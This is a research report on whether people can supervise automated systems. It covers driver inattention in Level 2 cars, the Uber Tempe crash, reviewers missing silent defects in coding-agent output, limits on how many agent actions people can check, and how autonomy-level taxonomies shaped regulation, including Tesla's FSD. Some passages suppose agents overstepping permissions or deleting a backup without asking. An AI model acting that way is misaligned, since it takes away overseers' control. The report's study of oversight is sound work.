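Every level between fully manual and fully automatic depends on a human supervisor. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road, an officer on the loop has to stop a mistaken attack, and a user who approves an agent's actions has to reject the harmful ones. These arrangements work only if the supervisor notices a failure, understands it and acts in time, and the definition of a level is no evidence that people can do this.

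### Noticing a failure

Drivers pay less attention to the road when the car steers and controls its own speed. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, filmed 29 volunteers, each of whom drove a Volvo for four weeks. The volunteers were more likely to use a phone, eat or groom themselves with the car's Level 2 feature on than without it. In two of the three groups, this behaviour became more common in the last two weeks. In the third, it was common from the start, taking up more than 30% of the time with the feature on, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. The groups had different software and driving habits, so we can't tell from the study why the third group was more distracted.

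IIHS also describes a study of 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a Tesla for a month. The car monitored their attention only by sensing slight turns of the steering wheel. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings. Between the first and fourth weeks, they learned to nudge the wheel in time to stop warnings from escalating, and the escalation rate fell by 64%. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they supervised the car better, because they also looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around the warnings. Some nudged the wheel and then went back to what they were doing. The sample is small enough for one person to skew the results, and a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked someone out of Autopilot.

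Trained supervisors have the same difficulty. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car's automated system to reach Level 4, and an employee sat behind the wheel to watch it and intervene. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. When it recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, partly to let the operator take over.

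The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid the crash.

She had already supervised the car on that route 73 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when failures are rare. If so, improving a supervised system removes some errors but makes people more likely to miss the rest.

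The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the agency should not have put the main blame on the operator, because a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine trips. But she was watching a show on her phone, which weakens this objection because it was a choice and not just a lapse of attention. Still, Uber could have expected some operators to make that choice. It had cameras pointed at them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and about five months before the crash it had started testing with one operator per car instead of two.

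The same problem occurs in cars that people can buy. In 2024, two Fords using the hands-free Level 2 feature BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on American motorways and killed three people. Ford's camera warned drivers only after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver glanced at the road three times, for a total of one second, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Each glance restarted the countdown, so the system classed the driver as attentive. The Philadelphia crash is harder to attribute to automation, because the driver had been drinking and was doing 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone.

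Accident reports cover cases in which supervision failed, so they can't show how often it prevents a crash. Crash rates are better evidence. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS analysis that compared cars with Level 2 features to the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance systems, such as automatic emergency braking. The Level 2 features did not lower the crash rate or clearly raise it. The analysis covered Nissans from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, so newer systems may differ.

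The national crash reports can't settle the matter. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85% of the total. Tesla learns of most of these crashes from data its cars transmit, whereas Ford found out about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum. A manufacturer with few reports may have safer cars, fewer cars or less knowledge of its crashes.

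### Understanding what went wrong

A driver can watch the road closely and still misjudge what the car will do. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignored vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for things like road signs and bridges. According to the NTSB, the owner's manual did not specifically mention this. Both Fords were travelling over 70 miles per hour towards stationary vehicles. A driver who had often seen the car slow for traffic would have had good reason to expect it to brake again, and might have lost a second or two waiting.

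When an AI agent fails, its finished work may still look plausible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it had an error that made the supplied checks fail. In the rest, it passed the checks but had a "silent" defect that broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

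Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was ready. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is not a general estimate of how well people review code. Ordinary reviewers may do worse, because few of them work with an agent that gets two out of three tasks wrong, and they therefore have fewer reminders to be careful.

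*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People given a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Military crews have made fatal mistakes of this kind. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery's system classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. The crew had the authority not to fire, but little reason to doubt what the screen showed. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and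 trust the system. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the US directive, and the researcher Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a similar task. In a study published in 2024, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an operator worse at supervising it. But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the results may not apply to trained crews.

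People also make such mistakes without automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos argues that people should still make such decisions in close ground combat, where they must infer intent from context, but he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. A supervisor can correct a mistake only if some of her information conflicts with it, and a Patriot crew that relies on the system's own classification has no such information.

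### Acting in time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. After an alert or a hazard, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 85 metres in that time. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer if they were holding a phone or another device, and 1.19 seconds longer if their eyes had been closed beforehand.

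Average takeover times in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from a test with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers were probably in no hurry. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time available, so takeover times partly measure how urgent the situation seemed.

The ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 is well above the average of 2.72 seconds, but Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that averages hide slow individuals and that collisions come from the slowest takeovers. Takeover time also doesn't measure how well someone drives afterwards, so a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane still scores well.

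Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Simulators are good for comparing two alerts under identical conditions, but nobody in them is in danger, and participants may guess that a takeover is coming. They took over a second faster the second time, which suggests that expectation or practice matters a great deal. A simulator session therefore can't show how someone will react to her first alert after a year of uneventful commuting.

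In military targeting, the number of decisions may matter more than reaction time. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, set out what Congress should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. To judge whether approval is meaningful, Congress would need to know at least how many targets an officer receives in an hour and how long it takes to check one properly.

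The share of an agent's work that a person can review depends on how many actions the agent proposes per hour and how long each one takes to check. If an agent proposes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one, she can check 120 an hour, or a fifth of them.

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to review each one. If the agent has to wait for her approval, it slows to a fifth of its speed, and her employer would need five reviewers to restore it. If it acts unless she objects, 480 actions an hour go ahead unchecked. If she tries to review every action at the agent's full speed, she has six seconds for each.

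Now suppose the agent doesn't wait and 1% of its actions are harmful. That is 12 harmful actions in two hours. A reviewer who picks actions at random would see two or three of them. If she recognised 39% of those, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed silent defects, she would stop about one and miss the other 11. This is probably optimistic, because those participants spent several minutes on each task and she would have 30 seconds.

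A company's records might not reveal the problem. A log of approvals shows that someone clicked a button, not that she read or understood the request. Keyboard and mouse activity isn't a good measure of attention either. When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed a silent defect, they had spent 62% of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading and thinking. When they missed one, the figure was 43%. Similarly, experienced Claude Code users' heavier use of automatic approval could reflect justified trust, or it could mean they have stopped trying to keep up.

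### Monitoring, alerts and training

Defenders of supervised systems can reply that most of these failures have remedies, such as having the system monitor the person supervising it. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two operators per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that detects when an operator looks away for several seconds, alerts the operator, and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem, though it had no trial measuring their effect.

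The two Fords also had driver monitoring, and the NTSB wants Ford to count short glances away over a longer period and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it. This would catch the pattern in San Antonio, but it would still measure where the driver looks, not what the driver has understood. Monitoring may be even less useful for people who review agents. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements, heart activity and breathing, and none of these reliably indicated whether someone would fix a silent defect.

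In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster after an alert with sound or vibration than after a purely visual one, although only a few studies support this figure. But a machine can give an alert only if it detects the problem. In Philadelphia, the Ford's software requested a collision warning at most 0.2 seconds before impact. Alerts therefore suit Level 3 cars, which must detect their own limits, better than Level 2 cars, whose drivers have to notice what the system misses. Similarly, a person supervising a coding agent has to notice the errors that the agent doesn't detect.

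The evidence for training is mixed. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they started the next three. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A warning may therefore wear off after a single success, though these numbers are small.

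Knowing how to do the work seems to help reviewers more than experience with the tool. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. Employers should therefore choose reviewers who could do the task themselves. Maintaining their skills may be harder. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

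### Asking only about consequential steps

It may be more effective to give the reviewer fewer decisions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that proposes 600 actions an hour would propose about five irreversible ones. A reviewer who approved only those would have 12 minutes for each, slightly more than participants in the coding experiment spent on tasks where they fixed the silent defect. Limiting review to these actions also fits how people already behave, since several of the AI users interviewed said they checked less when little was at stake.

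The other 595 actions would then go ahead without review, and some reversible actions are still harmful. If an agent puts the wrong price on 500 invoices, staff can correct them, but they might not discover the error until customers have paid. The agent also needs limits that software enforces, and someone has to check a sample of its routine work.

Much then depends on who decides which steps are consequential. If the agent decides, it may delete a backup without asking because it has misjudged how much the backup matters. If users write the rules in advance, they have to foresee what the agent might try. A company could test such rules using the design of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). That experiment has 18 actions. The task requires 11 of them, and the other 7 overreach. Afterwards, participants see what the assistant did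 and say whether they wanted it. Good rules would block only the 7 overreaching actions.

Sending the reviewer fewer requests doesn't guarantee that she will check them carefully. If nearly all of the five requests an hour turn out to be fine, she has the same reason to relax as the operator in Tempe. Her employer could measure this by occasionally inserting a request it knows to be wrong, but that would do no damage if approved, and counting how often she rejects it.

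## Why the same level number does not mean the same autonomy

At 3 a.m., an AI agent managing a mobile network detects dropped calls near one mast. It traces the fault to a radio unit in the base station and prepares a new configuration that moves traffic to the other units. It then messages the engineer on call, who has two minutes to cancel the change. If she doesn't, the agent applies the configuration and checks whether it worked.

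At step 6 of the undersea scale, the computer acts unless a person stops it in time, which is almost exactly this arrangement. The four newer families of scales fit the agent less well.

### The agent under each scheme

The driving standard covers only road vehicles, so strictly it has no level for this agent. A rater who applied its questions anyway would stop at the first and assign Level 0, because the agent neither steers nor controls speed. The comparison is more useful if repairing the network takes the place of driving. If the operator relies on the engineer to catch bad configurations, the agent is like a Level 2 car, which a driver must supervise. Otherwise, the level depends on what happens when a new configuration makes the fault worse. An agent that can always return the mast to a safe state by itself is like a Level 4 car, and one that sometimes needs the engineer for this is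 like a Level 3 car. The cancel window doesn't determine the level, because a person may be able to take over at any of these levels.

For the telecom levels, a rater goes through five kinds of task. The agent does four of them, since it gathers the data, analyses them, chooses a remedy and carries it out. The engineer's right to cancel doesn't lower the level, because the 3GPP framework gives priority to human-reviewed decisions even at Level 5. The level therefore depends on who did the fifth task, turning the goal into rules. If engineers wrote the rules, the agent is at Level 3. If they gave it a target, such as keeping dropped calls below 1%, and it works out how to meet it, the agent is at Level 4. Either rating covers only faults in the radio network and doesn't depend on who would respond if the repair failed.

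The loop terms also work for phone masts, although Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover masts. The engineer is on the loop for two minutes. After that, she stays on it only if she can still reverse the change in time to prevent harm. Otherwise, she is out of the loop. In the directive's terms, the agent is like an autonomous weapon because it chooses what to act on, and like an operator-supervised one only if she can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. Neither set of terms specifies how much time she needs, and two minutes may be plenty if she is at her desk but useless if she is asleep at home.

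This repair gets a different rating on each agent scale. On Feng and colleagues' scale, Level 5 is probably the closest fit. The agent acts without the engineer's consent, so she isn't an approver (Level 4), but she isn't quite an observer (Level 5) because she can block one change without shutting the agent down. She may not even be the user, whom they define as whoever made the original request, since an alarm started this repair. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, the agent is multi-step if it uses ready-made tools and fully autonomous if it writes and runs its own script, whether or not anyone can cancel. Under Zheng and colleagues' method, the operator could allow the repair at A3 if the change is reversible, but would probably have to justify A4 if it isn't.

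An agent that works towards a target, can always undo its own failed changes and needs no supervision would therefore be at Level 4 for both driving and telecoms. The two ratings match only by coincidence, as becomes clear when one feature of the agent changes at a time:

| Version of the agent | Driving level, by analogy | Telecom level | Closest level on Feng and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
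| Pursues a target and can undo its own failed changes | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Same, but sometimes needs the engineer to undo a failed change | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Same as the first, but follows rules that engineers wrote | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Same as the first, but waits for the engineer to approve each change | Unclear | 3 or 4 | 4 |

If an engineer approves every change a system makes, its level is unclear on both the driving and telecom scales. On the driving scale, a car that waits for a remote helper's advice can still be Level 4, but a car that needed advice for every manoeuvre would hardly be doing all the driving. On the telecom scale, shared decisions belong to Level 3, yet TM Forum's target for Level 4 allows manual review of high-risk commands.

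### Distinctions that the numbers blur

A capable agent under tight limits can have the same level as a weak agent that needs those limits. If an operator makes the capable agent wait for approval, the agent loses a permission but is no worse at finding faults. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) makes a similar distinction between ability, which it calls self-sufficiency, and permission, which it calls self-directedness, meaning freedom from outside control. NASA didn't fully use the abilities of its early Mars rovers, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers managed the rovers closely. The opposite mistake is to let a machine act freely in situations it can't handle.

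A level assigned for one task also doesn't describe the whole system. While the agent waits for the engineer's answer about one mast, it may be restarting a second without asking anyone and only reporting a problem at a third. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, describes how a system can be at several levels at once. Grading each feature separately avoids this problem in cars because, as ISO/SAE note, the user experiences the features one after another. A network agent can do all its jobs at the same time, so an engineer who knows it is "Level 4" still doesn't know which of its changes she can stop.

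The telecom label "shared" covers both agents that need a person's approval and agents that a person can only veto. The difference matters most when nobody answers. If the engineer sleeps through the message, an agent that needs her approval leaves the mast faulty until morning, while one she can only veto goes ahead and changes the configuration. Either could be safer, because the fault may be blocking emergency calls, but a bad configuration could block them too, perhaps over a larger area.

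Most of the levels also don't cover who chose the agent's goal. An agent could make opposite decisions about the same radio unit depending on whether its target is for dropped calls or energy use. The telecom levels grade the choice of goal most directly, through intent. The ISO/SAE levels leave it out on purpose. Even if a robotaxi fleet's software chooses the destinations, ISO/SAE treat the software as serving purposes that a dispatcher has defined.

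### The argument against ladders

Some critics think numbered levels are misleading even within a single field. They argue that levels imply that autonomy is a single quantity, that machines acquire it in a fixed order, and that a higher level is better. If these implications are false, designers who follow the numbers may build the wrong machines, and users may misunderstand the ones they have.

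The Defense Science Board criticised treating autonomy as a single quantity. It reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels, found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and recommended abandoning the levels. It objected mainly that levels draw attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. A programme that treats the levels as milestones can end up with gaps between the automated functions, which the military has to fill with extra staff. Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as if they were equivalent. They were responding to the board's report and quote it at length, so their criticism is not independent of the board's.

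They also deny that there is a fixed order, since a machine can have a lot of freedom and little ability, or the reverse. Airlines provide better evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes a working group of the US aviation regulator on several airlines that had adopted strict levels for cockpit automation. After using them in training and flight, some concluded that the levels assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, in combinations that don't form a sequence. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

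Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *Technology and Society*, mainly criticise the assumption that moving up the levels is an improvement. They argue that the driving levels make full automation look like the natural goal, which favours better sensors and more computing power over detailed maps or smarter roads. London's Victoria Line has been automated since 1968 with simple technology, because its surroundings are tightly controlled. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles at Heathrow Airport were both labelled Level 4 but had little else in common. ISO/SAE deny that a higher level is better, but Stayton and Stilgoe reply that people don't read numbered categories that way. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan said his own levels were never intended as "a prescription for designing automation".

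### Alternatives to a ladder

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), would replace the ladder with two axes, one for automation and one for human control. On a ladder, a machine gains automation only as people lose control, but he thinks good design can often provide plenty of both. He illustrates this with pain relief after surgery:

- A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control.
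- A machine that chooses the dose from sensor readings adds automation, but the patient still has little say.
- A trigger that the patient squeezes adds control, with a lockout of typically six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose.
- His preferred design keeps the trigger, works out a suitable dose for that patient, explains the limits and lets a hospital control centre monitor the device.

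The operator of the network agent could similarly give the engineer more control without automating less, by showing her exactly what will change and letting her reverse the change in the morning. This is probably the most useful idea in the debate for a designer, but Shneiderman leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future research.

Researchers also disagree about whether a highly automated machine always needs much human control. Ben Shneiderman accepts that airbags and pacemakers have to act without it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies his two axes, automation and human control, more strictly and treats high autonomy with low human control as a problem, for example in trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader reacts.

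The Defense Science Board proposed a framework with no scale. Designers would consider which people the automation supports, from vehicle operators to mission commanders, and how the division of work changes during a mission. They would also examine trade-offs, such as between doing well on expected problems and coping with surprises. For the network agent, this would mean asking whether software tuned to common faults might fail badly on a rare one. These questions are useful to a designer, but they don't sort systems into groups, so a regulator couldn't use them to decide which operators need a permit.

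### What levels can predict

Defenders of levels reply that the degree of automation predicts how people will perform. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies. With more automation, people performed better and had a lower workload while the machine worked, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

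Mica Endsley, another human-factors researcher, describes a similar "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), in which supervisors become less aware and less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Endsley's slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, include the level of autonomy among the choices a designer must make. If Endsley is right, the network operator should expect the engineer to be worse at catching a bad configuration when the agent usually decides alone than when she regularly chooses between remedies herself.

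The evidence for trained staff is weaker. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies included anyone other than students. Wickens and colleagues report that in Jamieson and Skraaning's own later experiment, nuclear plant operators became more aware of the situation with more automation. They dispute that this was a proper test, because a valve failed rather than the software helping the operators, and there may have been too few crews to reveal an effect. They still accept that the effect in complex workplaces is an open question. Their analysis supports the claim that the degree of automation matters, at least in laboratories, but it doesn't validate any particular set of numbered levels.

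A more practical defence of levels is that law needs thresholds, but a legal threshold needs only one boundary that people can check. An inspector can't decide whether a duty applies to a system from its position on a graph with no units. She could decide using a rule that covers, for instance, any system that may act when nobody answers its message. The network agent clearly falls under that rule, whatever its level.

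### Where the criticisms apply

| Scheme | Does it measure one quantity? | Does it have a fixed order? | Does it imply a gain from climbing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving levels | Partly, since Level 5 also depends on where the car can drive | Yes, by definition | ISO/SAE deny it, but many readers assume it |
| Telecom levels | No, they combine five kinds of task | Yes in the level table, but not in the scores | Yes, openly |
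| US weapons categories | No, they depend on target selection and supervision | No | No, and more autonomy often brings more review |
| Feng and colleagues | Roughly, the user's involvement | Mostly | No, the level is a design choice |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Yes, the model's control over the program | Yes | No, they oppose the top level |

The criticisms apply most strongly to the telecom scores, because they average different kinds of tasks and operators have publicly set goals for raising them. An engineer on night duty can't tell from such a score what she is responsible for.

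For driving, the criticism of the order is only partly right. The levels do form a consistent order, but engineers don't have to develop the abilities in that order. Some Level 2 cars, for example, can stop themselves. The criticism that the levels imply higher is better is fair to make of how companies and journalists use them, but less fair to make of the standard's text.

The argument mostly does not apply to the weapons categories, because they are not numbered and developers have some reason to avoid the more autonomous ones. Mitchell and colleagues' scale does rank its levels in order, but only by how much control the model has over a program. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to judge how closely people supervise an agent, or quotes a level without naming the scale.

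## Which taxonomies have supported oversight requirements

An official can enforce a duty only if she can establish who owes it, whether it applies and what happens if they ignore it. A category that carries a duty therefore has to meet five conditions:

1. It names a responsible party. An official has to address a notice or a fine to someone. If the rule is only that "a human" reviews each action, the maker, the operator and the user can all point to each other.
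2. It turns on something observable, such as a setting, a log entry or the machine's behaviour. People can't follow a rule if they can't tell whether it applies to them.
3. It states the conditions in which it holds. A system that needs no supervision on a motorway may need it in a town, so a duty without conditions would be too strict in one place or too lax in the other.
4. Someone other than the maker can check it. Some facts, such as what is in private source code, are observable only to the maker, who has a reason to interpret them favourably once the category costs money.
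5. A breach has consequences. Otherwise companies that comply bear a cost that their competitors avoid.

The table's assessments of the driving, telecom and agent schemes exclude any requirements that laws add to those schemes. Its assessment of the weapons categories includes the duties attached to them, because the same directive sets out both.

| Condition | Driving levels | Telecom levels | US weapons categories | Agent scales |
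|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Partly: the driver or user, but not the company | No, only "human" or "system" | Yes | Some give the user a role |
| Observable | Partly, since the level depends on design intent | Partly, through questionnaire answers | Partly, since target selection may leave no trace | Varies, and easiest for scales based on code |
| Stated conditions | Yes, together with the operational design domain | Yes, one scenario at a time | Partly, with no fixed maximum for area or time | Rarely |
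| Outside check | No, the maker assigns the level | Yes, if the operator asks for a review | Only within the government | Rarely, since most products are closed |
| Consequences | No | No | Yes, the weapon can't go ahead | No |
| Enforceable duties so far | Many, through traffic law | None | Yes, within the military | None based on a level |

On their own, the driving levels meet these conditions less well than one might expect from their success in law. They define a clear role for the person in the car but place no requirements on the company, which also assigns the level.

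The telecom levels do better on external verification, although TM Forum rates its own members. They do worst on assigning responsibility, because anyone on the staff could be responsible for a "shared" task.

Only the weapons categories trigger duties directly, probably because the department that wrote them also decides which weapons to develop.

Each agent scale meets different conditions. Mitchell and colleagues' levels are easy to check for anyone who has the code, but they don't give a person any role. Feng and colleagues give the user a role, but that user can be another AI agent, which can't be fined. Zheng and colleagues come closest to meeting all the conditions, since an organisation's reviewers set a limit and can refuse permission, but the organisation makes this rule for itself and no outsider enforces it.

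A government can add an inspector and a penalty to almost any category, but a category that doesn't establish who does what, such as a telecom score that averages several tasks, is much harder to repair. A regulator who wanted to impose duties on telecom operators would probably have to use the separate answers behind the score or write a new category.

### Did the driving levels make the duties possible?

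California's rules give J3016 level numbers direct legal effect, and they are the best evidence that a taxonomy has supported oversight requirements. The state's 2026 rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, define an autonomous vehicle as one that is "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. A company with a driverless testing permit must apply for a modification before it makes a vehicle capable of operating at a different level, according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025).

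J3016's concepts also changed what companies report. California used to require a report whenever a test vehicle left autonomous mode, even if the driver was only being cautious. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. The department now requires a report when a test driver takes over because a fault prevented the system from driving reliably, which is one of J3016's triggers for fallback. It also adopted J3016's definition of a remote assistant after companies complained that its own draft didn't match industry standards.

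California passed its autonomous vehicle law in 2012, before the first edition of J3016 came out in January 2014. The law requires test drivers to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and be able to take over immediately (quoted in Stanford CIS, 2021). A legislature can write these requirements without a scale of autonomy levels. J3016 later provided California with a more precise boundary, so officials did not have to invent one.

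Britain's decision not to use the J3016 levels is the strongest evidence that they aren't necessary. The English and Scottish law commissions started from a 2018 British law, under which a vehicle is driving itself if no one is controlling it or needs to monitor it. They defended drawing a single boundary by arguing that, although the technology forms a continuum, "humans either pay attention or they do not". They chose the term "self-driving" partly because J3016 doesn't use it.

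Even so, they borrowed heavily from J3016. They used its concepts of the dynamic driving task and operational design domain, based their test on the kinds of monitoring it describes, and adopted its distinction between monitoring the road and noticing an alert.

Legislators therefore took one distinction from J3016, whether a person has to watch, along with a set of definitions, and did the rest themselves.

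The telecom levels are just as detailed but have no duties attached. One likely reason for the difference is that officials already controlled access to the road and the Pentagon already controlled which weapons it bought, so both could refuse permission. Another is that cars and weapons can kill people directly. With only four families of scales to compare, we can't tell which reason matters more.

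### Tesla and Level 2

A permit requirement that starts at Level 3 gives companies a reason to stay at Level 2. The best-documented dispute over this concerns Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software, which the company was testing on city streets by late 2020.

That November, Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the software could not recognise or respond to things such as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In December, Tesla's lawyer Eric Williams wrote that neither Autopilot nor FSD "is an autonomous system", Carscoops reported. Williams added that even the final release would be Level 2.

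California DMV (2021) released notes of a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021. Tesla's pilot then had 824 vehicles, 71 of them with people who didn't work for Tesla, and the company planned to double the pilot's size. Officials asked about Elon Musk's prediction that Tesla would reach Level 5 by the end of the year. According to the notes, CJ Moore of Tesla replied that this didn't match "engineering reality". He said that Tesla was at Level 2 and would need one or two million miles per driver interaction to move higher. In April, the department wrote that Tesla would seek the appropriate permits before anyone operated a Level 3 feature on public roads.

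J3016 contains no such threshold. It classifies a test vehicle by the product its maker intends to sell. In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021), law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman argued on this basis that Tesla had assigned FSD the wrong level. They quoted Tesla's description of a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat" and concluded that FSD was Level 4, or at least Level 3, even though testers supervised it.

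Tesla's documents also support the opposite conclusion. The same description made unsupervised use depend on much better reliability and on regulatory approval, and Williams had written that the final release would be Level 2. Level 2 was correct if the intended product was a supervised feature for city streets, but Widen and Koopman were right if it was the car Tesla was promising for later. J3016 can't settle this because it relies on the maker to identify the intended product.

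Widen and Koopman also wrote that they had found no unambiguous statement by Tesla that the test version itself was Level 2. The department's notes and its April letter weaken this point, since both report that Tesla called the test version Level 2, though in the department's words.

Tesla described its software as Level 2, which kept it outside California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles. JURIST also claims that Tesla used the label in the hope of avoiding regulation, but this is an inference about motive. Tesla said it used the label because the software had limited abilities and needed a driver.

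The department initially agreed with Tesla after seeing demonstrations and taking expert advice. In January 2022 it said it was "revisiting" that view, according to Hawkins in *California is ‘revisiting’ Tesla’s Full Self-Driving beta in light of ‘dangerous’ videos*.

Under the 2026 rules, the department can determine a vehicle's level from any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the media. The department says it listed these examples for clarity, and any link to the Tesla dispute is an inference. The rule would help in a similar case, though, because a company's public promises can now count as evidence of its design goal. The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI similarly disregard exclusions in a provider's terms that its advertising contradicts.

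### The disputes over Tesla's marketing

The department also accused Tesla of false advertising. Tesla replied that officials had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since it began using them in 2014 and 2016, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023).

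In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's decision that both names were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge described a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026).

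The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla made the required changes and avoided a suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

Tesla then sued to overturn the decision (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). The company says the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

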